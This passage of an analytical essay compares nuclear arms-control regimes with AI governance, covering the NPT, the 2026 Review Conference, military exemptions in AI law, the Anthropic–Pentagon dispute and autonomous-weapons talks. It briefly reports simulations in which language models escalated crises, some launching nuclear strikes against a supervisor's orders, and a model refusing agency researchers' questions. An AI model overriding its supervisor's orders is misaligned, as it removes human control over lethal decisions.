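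The two sides' promises also differ in precision. A state without weapons must start negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Article VI has no timetable, target or inspectors. The compliance condition given earlier depends on p, the chance that others catch a violation in time. For Article VI, p has little meaning, because nobody can name the day on which a nuclear state stopped negotiating in good faith. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the article obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but it set no deadline.

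The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. Dissatisfied states without weapons could therefore press for more by threatening to let it expire or to renew it only briefly. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Since then a dissatisfied state's main threat has been to leave, which Article X allows on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

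### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Other forecasts from that decade went as high as 25 or 30. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only ten have built them, and nine have them now. South Africa secretly made six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the Soviet warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed.

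The treaty is not the only thing that has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes their spread largely to the market for nuclear technology. When several suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other unless powerful states stop the sales. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped such sales during the Cold War, but she warns that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own bombs. These explanations overlap with the treaty's effect, because the treaty gave the superpowers a legal basis for demanding restraint from buyers and sellers.

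Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

How other states treated countries outside the treaty depended partly on how useful those countries were to them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being", as quoted by the historian Hal Brands in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of research on proliferation. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology although it had not opened all its facilities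 to inspection. India thus obtained some of the treaty's benefits without giving up its weapons.

The record on disarmament is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates that the world had just under 40,000 warheads when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The number rose to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, less than a third of the 1968 total. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from decisions each made alone as the Cold War ended. Very few came from negotiations under the NPT itself.

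New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that the two arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. China is building up its forces quickly, and France has announced an expansion. Even the large cuts after 1986 did not change any state's legal status, since a nuclear-weapon state with 300 warheads has the same exemption as one with 5,000.

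### Apartheid, cartel or bargain

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the most famous protest against the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in 1998 after India's nuclear tests. The nuclear powers said that their weapons kept the peace among themselves. Singh argued that the same logic should apply to India, which bordered nuclear-armed China and had no nuclear ally. He thought that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had made the division permanent.

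The comparison with apartheid has limits, because states chose to join the NPT and may leave it, but it fits in one respect. A country's class depends on whether it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and later good conduct cannot change that. But India responded to this inequality by claiming the privilege of nuclear weapons for itself. Pakistan also tested openly, so it is doubtful that India became safer, and the countries that had kept their side of the bargain gained nothing.

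Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, had made the same complaint in more general terms. In *Arms Control and World Order* (1976), he argued that the superpowers used arms control to preserve their own dominance as well as to prevent war. Bull thought that states need some order among themselves and that great powers often supply it, but that this order is fragile if the rest of the world thinks it serves only the powerful. More recent historical work supports his reading of the superpowers' motives. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance because they feared that an upset could lead to war between them.

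*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) gives the fullest account of how the superpowers cooperated. Scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb, or as a cartel, in which the strong imposed their terms. Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model in which the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. A few states want nuclear weapons whatever anyone else does, so the superpowers have to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers can manage it only if most states comply without it.

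Each superpower also had to trust the other not to arm its allies. If the United States had restrained West Germany while the Soviet Union helped its own allies build bombs, the Americans would have borne the burden of non-proliferation and ended up worse off. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in colluding to their experience with newly armed allies. France became harder for Washington to manage once it had its own nuclear weapons, and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the NPT or broke it, and found that these reactions supported their theory. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier statistical studies had not found.

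Some historians doubt this account of the motive. Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Brands, argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about Germany, and that the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other. On either account, keeping other countries dependent was part of the aim. An ally that cannot defend itself without American missiles is open to domination, in Pettit's sense, by the United States, even if the ally is content. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether the regime will survive if the United States stops paying for enforcement, and whether China will collude as the Soviet Union did.

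The case for the treaty is that states without nuclear weapons have a strong interest of their own in keeping their neighbours from getting them. If Brazil arms itself, Argentina is less safe, whatever weapons the United States has. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that most states would rather give up the bomb than live in a world full of nuclear powers.

Suppose there are fifteen states, and each gains 5 units of security from having nuclear weapons but loses 2 for every other state that has them. If all fifteen are armed, each ends up with 5 − 14 × 2 = −23. The table compares that outcome with an arrangement like the NPT, in which only five are armed, and with complete disarmament.

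| Who is armed | Each of the five | Each of the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen states | −23 | −23 |
| Only the five | −3 | −10 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The unequal treaty leaves all fifteen states better off than they would be if everyone were armed, though the five gain 20 and the others only 13. It leaves the ten worse off by 10 than they would be under disarmament. Defenders of the NPT usually compare it with a world in which everyone is armed, while critics compare it with disarmament, so much of their disagreement is about which alternative was ever available. The treaty also needs enforcement because, in this example, any one of the ten could gain 5 by building a bomb while the other nine held back.

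The result depends on how much harm a neighbour's weapons do. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, believed that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, and that more of them "may be better". If each armed state lowered every other state's payoff by c instead of 2, the ten would get −5c under the treaty and 5 − 14c with everyone armed, so they would be better off without the treaty if c were below 5/9. Few governments seem to share Waltz's confidence. The NPT has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

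The example leaves out how the five can use their advantage. A score of −10 covers the danger of living with other states' nuclear weapons, but a government without them may also have to give way in disputes that never come near war. If that pressure were severe enough, even a state that valued its neighbours' restraint might decide that the treaty was a bad bargain.

### The Review Conference of 2026

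The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working, and they decide by consensus. In May 2026 they ended a four-week conference in New York without an agreed document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Disputes over Iran and over disarmament continued throughout the meeting, and both affected the outcome.

The dispute over Iran prevented agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that paragraph 15 of the final draft stated that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the document to the delegates for adoption.

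The earlier failures also came from regional conflicts. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops were occupying. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the 2026 conference might have failed even without the dispute over Iran, since disputes over Zaporizhzhia and North Korea were also unresolved.

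The dispute over disarmament had already weakened the document before it failed. Although the five nuclear-weapon states were accusing one another of arms racing and secret tests, Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together "methodically" to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last:

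- references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor to New START and to a policy of no first use;
- criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals;
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons;
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

A reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also cut. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The treaty has required negotiations since 1970, so the five were resisting a restatement of an existing duty. The other parties did keep one passage that the United States had tried to remove, a call for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests.

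The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft. If Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, the conference might well have succeeded, with a document that committed the nuclear powers to less than earlier ones had. The resistance on disarmament is therefore better evidence that the treaty favours the strong than the conference's failure is. Any single government, nuclear-armed or not, could block consensus in 2026, but it took all five exempt states, despite their deep political divisions, to remove so much of the text about their own obligations.

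The treaty's legal duties continue without an agreed document, and the next conference is due in 2031. Most other states have so far kept their side of the bargain, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would do so regardless.

### A ban without exemptions

Governments that had lost patience with Article VI wrote a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It has been in force since January 2021. Its rules are the same for every member. None may develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's, or help anyone to do these things. The treaty has no cut-off date exempting states that acquired nuclear weapons earlier, and no member can veto amendments.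 A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a deadline, supervised by an international authority that the members have not yet designated.

By late 2026 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying. None of them has nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in December 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The delegates agreed on a programme to help victims of nuclear tests and called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

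The example of the fifteen states shows why the nine nuclear-armed states stay out of the prohibition treaty. Each of the five armed states in the example would score 0 instead of −3 if everyone disarmed. But a state that disarmed alone would fall from −3 to −8, because the other four would still have their weapons. If all the others disarmed, the last armed state would score 5 by keeping its weapons but 0 by giving them up. An equal ban therefore requires the armed states to disarm together and detect cheating reliably, and the treaty leaves most of the arrangements for this to later negotiations.

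The NPT already stops most other countries from building bombs, so a nuclear power that joined the new treaty would also give up its arsenal in return for very little extra restraint by others. In a joint statement in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence. No NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The ban on possession changed little for most of the countries that did join, because Article II of the NPT already bound them.

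The ban on nuclear weapons applies the same rule to every state, but it has removed no weapons because the states that have them refuse to join. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, so that voters and banks turn against them. They cite the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which many states joined although the largest military powers stayed out. That precedent looks weaker now that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, have left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack.

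South Africa presided over the 2026 conference. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said there that it was the only one to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. He argued that growing international tension made disarmament more urgent. But South Africa gave up its bombs when tension was falling. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ordered their destruction, cited the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the end of the Cold War among his reasons, and none of South Africa's neighbours had a bomb.

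## Civil use restricted, military use exempt

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts particular states, whereas laws on AI more often exempt a purpose, usually a military one. Every government has the same legal freedom under such an exemption, but it is worth most to those with large armed forces and good AI to equip them with. The exemption also lets a state do things with AI that it forbids its own citizens and companies to do.

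### The exclusions in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for many others. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds for any "type of entity", so it covers a private contractor that builds a targeting system as well as the army that ordered it.

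Recital 24, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, covers mixed cases. If the police borrow a military system to watch a demonstration, the Act applies. If a company sells the same product to hospitals and the army, it must comply, but the army's use stays outside the Act. A system designed for civilians also falls outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it for national security. The Act bans building a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security-camera footage. This ban applies to shops and police forces but not to an intelligence service acting only for national security, though human-rights law may still restrict what that service does.

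The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. The exclusion for national security is weaker, because a government may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

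These exclusions exist partly for constitutional reasons. The EU's members never gave it power over national security, which its founding treaty calls the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence since 1949. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act also says that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Documentation and registration duties written for commercial products would also suit secret programmes poorly, and few governments want to restrict their own forces while a rival's remain unrestricted.

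The objection to exempting military use is that the same general-purpose model can serve both civil and military purposes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defence contractors forming partnerships with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A company can train a model for office work and sell it for military planning without changing it much. The European AI laws restrict civil uses and exempt military ones, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also sorts uses by purpose, forbids hostile uses and permits civil ones.

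This movement between civil and military work makes the exemption less serious in one respect. A company that sells the same model to civilians and the army has to test and document it for the civilian market, so the army gets a tested model. The exemption would do more harm under a cap on capabilities. If a government limited civilian training runs but exempted its defence ministry, only the military would have the most capable models.

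### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no comparable AI act. The limits on how its armed forces use a commercial model come from general law, the forces' own policies and the supplier's contract. In 2026 the terms of one such contract led to a legal dispute between the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using Claude for military purposes in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that a dispute with Anthropic began when the department sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Metz (2026),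 in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports that the company wanted assurances about both and that the government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute was mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used.

After negotiations broke down, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, retaliated on 27 February and 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

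The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
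| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found Anthropic's products to be no meaningful threat to national security and the designation to be "unlawful retaliation". Her order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed, but the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

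The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that the 2018 statute does not require one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the judges. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malice.

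For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under the 2018 statute, while the California injunction blocks the wider measures. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

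### Whether a supplier or a government should set the limits

The government's first argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a company's directors. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the army would have to check a different list of forbidden missions for each piece of software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

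Pettit's idea of domination also supports the government's position, because a company that could switch off an army's essential software whenever it disapproved of a mission would dominate that army and the country it defends.

Anthropic's side replies that a supplier has this kind of power only if the customer cannot go elsewhere, and that refusing to sell a product for some uses is ordinary business. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, supported the company in a brief that MeriTalk describes. They warned that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also thought that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, and that the government would lose access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, if it excluded the company.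 The government considered Anthropic's models important enough to suspend foreign access to them in June 2026.

A supplier may also know better than its customer where a product fails. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would behave in a real weapon. Still, the results are a reason a developer might hesitate to promise that its model is ready for use in weapons.

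A government customer's promise to use an AI model only lawfully is weaker than it sounds when the customer writes some of the rules and the law predates the technology. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main specific restraint on them is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Constitution and several statutes limit surveillance of Americans, but agencies have bought location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. AI makes it much easier to combine such records into a picture of someone's life.

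Contract terms are a poor substitute for better law. They depend on the convictions of one company's managers, and a competitor can win the business by asking for fewer restrictions. The government has a better claim than a supplier to set the limits, but that claim is strongest when Congress has set some. It is a much weaker justification for punishing a supplier who asks for limits that Congress has not considered.

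### The talks on autonomous weapons

Recital 24 leaves lethal AI to international law, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last banned a new type of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995.

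In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to use the experts' report as the basis for a one-year negotiation of a binding protocol. But the United States and Russia had already weakened that report. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (Russia did not drop its objections), their delegations spent about fifteen hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

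*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed at the decisive conference in Geneva in November. The article appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the "protocol" had become "an instrument", which might or might not be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". At about half past three in the morning, "negotiate" was replaced with "elaborate" and the prohibitions were removed.

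Countries therefore agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

It is less clear who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused the Russians of deliberately dragging out the talks but said the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. The American government does prefer to leave controls to each state under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Accounts of the French and German positions conflict.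 Bot Mutiny lists both countries among fifty states that called for a negotiating mandate in October, whereas RBC-Ukraine lists them among those that opposed binding law in November.

The division was not simply between strong and weak states. RBC-Ukraine lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. China may give up little by supporting a ban, because in 2018 it proposed a very narrow one, limited to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. The list also includes Ukraine, which is developing autonomous drones for its war with Russia.

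Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons say that existing law is enough. But the International Committee of the Red Cross points out that an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, and a commander who does not know what the weapon will attack cannot easily judge whether the attack will be proportionate.

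Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates they would have the votes. A treaty adopted there would then face the same problem as the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the states with those weapons have refused to join.

### Whether major powers give up only what they can replace

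Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect this resistance, since they found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of their claim because it looks at first like a counterexample. It has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties, with no class of privileged states and no exemption for armies. The United States and Russia declared by far the largest stockpiles, and both had to destroy them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than ten years late. By then the parties had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared.

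But Russia and the United States had substitutes for chemical weapons. William Perry, the American defence secretary, told the Senate in 1996 that the United States could make a devastating response to a chemical attack without using nuclear weapons, but he declined to rule out using them. President Nixon had reasoned similarly about biological weapons, which he renounced in 1969. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

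Gas was also losing its military value. Masks and suits protect trained troops fairly well, the wind can carry gas back to the side that released it, and old shells leak in storage. Many people also found gas abhorrent. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that usefulness alone cannot explain why armies have so rarely used gas, since they have kept other weapons that are just as cruel. His argument is compatible with the argument from substitutes, because a government finds it easier to respect a taboo when it gives up little by doing so.

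So the convention is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, partly because "powerful" and "ready substitute" are loose terms. After a state gives up a weapon, one can nearly always name a replacement or decide that the weapon wasn't powerful. Having a substitute also doesn't guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

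The claim is more useful as a forecast. A remotely piloted drone can replace an autonomous one in many roles, but not where the enemy jams the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Such jamming is already common in Ukraine, and it gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy. AI as a whole has no obvious substitute because it can perform so many military tasks. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, major powers may accept limits on particular AI weapons for which they have alternatives, but are unlikely to accept a general limit on military AI.

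### The Arab states and Israel's nuclear weapons

Giving up chemical weapons can be a much larger sacrifice for a state without nuclear weapons than for one that has them. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments, with Israel in mind, argued that chemical disarmament should go together with nuclear disarmament. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, Egypt, Syria, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and Lebanon did not sign, although several other Arab states did.

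All but Egypt have since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt still cites Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Egypt ratified in 1981, as reasons for staying out. Israel signed the chemical convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

A ban with equal terms can have unequal effects. Suppose that chemical weapons are worth 3 units of security to a state with no stronger deterrent and nothing extra to a nuclear-armed state, and that each state loses h when its rival has them. If both states join a ban and keep it, the nuclear state gains h and the other gains h − 3. With h = 4, both benefit, but the nuclear state gains 4 and the other gains 1. With h = 2, the nuclear state gains 2 and the other loses 1. If only the non-nuclear state joins, it gives up 3 and gets nothing in return, which is roughly how Egypt describes its own position.

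The strength of the Arab argument depends on whether chemical weapons deterred Israel, and their history makes this doubtful. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Syria used it in its civil war. None of them used it against Israel, and none of their victims had nuclear weapons. People in weaker states were therefore among those who had the most to gain from the ban. Most Arab governments eventually joined without any nuclear concession from Israel, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

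An equal ban can favour states with stronger weapons of another kind and still be worth joining for other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention removed a cheap deterrent that poorer states could afford and left the expensive one, nuclear weapons, untouched. But it also removed a weapon that armies had used mostly against people who had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly protect civilians everywhere but be a greater military loss for a country that relies on cheap autonomous drones than for one with a large air force and nuclear missiles.

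## Hidden violations and the difficulty of verification

When most states obey a ban on a weapon, a state that secretly breaks it benefits, because the weapon gives a greater advantage when nobody else has one. For example, two rivals might agree to limit their nuclear warheads, and one might hide 20 more than the limit allows.

| Agreed limit for each side | Cheater's real total | Cheater's advantage |
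|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 2% more than its rival |
| 10 | 30 | Three times as many |
| 0 | 20 | A monopoly |

The numbers are only an illustration, but the economist Thomas Schelling made the underlying point in a 1962 essay on the role of deterrence in total disarmament.

The advantage that hidden warheads give in a war depends on how many of the victim's warheads would survive an attack. Suppose that a cheater hides 20 warheads above the agreed limit, that each of its rival's warheads stands at a known site, and that an attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. With a limit of 1,000, the cheater could fire one warhead at each site, but about 200 of its rival's would survive and it would have only 20 left. With a limit of 10, it could fire two at each site, have about a two-in-three chance of destroying all ten, and keep ten in reserve. The rival would be much safer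 with its ten warheads on submarines, but with a limit of zero it would have none to put there.

Deep cuts therefore need better verification than shallow ones, and the same applies to a cap on AI capability. A secret training run of 10^25 operations gains its owner nothing if several developers train models with 10^26, but if a treaty holds everyone to 10^24, the same run uses ten times as much computing as any legal one.

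### Rearmament as a deterrent

Disarmament cannot remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, thought that even a disarmed world would depend on deterrence. A government tempted to rearm would know that its rivals could rearm too. He suggested that former nuclear powers might make it known that they would promptly respond to any sign of rearmament by rearming themselves. He described a country's nuclear capability as a schedule of how many weapons it could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, but he thought India, which had already made some, might need only a few weeks.

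Schelling doubted that this kind of deterrence would be stable. The first state to rebuild a few weapons could bomb its rivals' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in to dismantle them. In a crisis, every government would have a reason to start rebuilding before the others. Inspectors could not rule out a secret head start, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He expected "a nervous world" and preferred to keep nuclear weapons, but far fewer of them.

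Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that a small number of warheads would not be decisive and that the prospect of enforcement would deter breakout. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s gives him some support, since the United States gained little from it in Europe. But a government that had just caught a rival rebuilding a forbidden arsenal might take more risks than American leaders did then.

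The threat to respond in kind might work better for AI in one respect. A state that obeys a cap on training could keep its chips and engineers, and start a larger run when it caught a rival cheating. If both had equal hardware, its delay would equal the time it took to notice the violation plus the time it took to prepare its own run. If noticing took 30 days and preparing took 20, the cheater would finish 50 days ahead. If the state noticed only after the cheater had finished a run of several months, the lead would be much longer, and the cheater could already be using its model.

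### Inspection as espionage

Inspections could help meet the compliance condition given earlier, g ≤ p(b + s), by raising p, the chance of catching a violation in time, but states often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see where a country is weak, and a state will not open its bases if a rival could use that information to attack more effectively.

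Coe and Vaynman represent the problem with a model in which one state may arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount that both states apply to the future, the first state resists the temptation to arm in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. In the model, success is obvious to everyone. S is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting, which is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying to get them.

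Suppose S = 10, λ = 0.2, k = 2 and G = 50 under a total ban. The temptation on the right-hand side is 8, so τ must be at least 0.75. Under a cap of a hundred warheads, cheating changes the balance of power less, so G might fall to 30. The temptation would then be 4, and τ would need to be only 0.25.

Suppose that any inspection good enough to raise τ above 0.6 would also reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The cap is still possible with τ anywhere between 0.25 and 0.6, but the ban is not, although both states would be better off under it than in an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only compliance, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

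Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. It did so mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was in charge of both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that if full inspections had not endangered Saddam, they would have averted the war. This is hard to test, because the United States also wanted him removed, but the case shows that a state with nothing illegal to hide may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

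The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, which France demanded and Britain refused. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's low stocks of war material.

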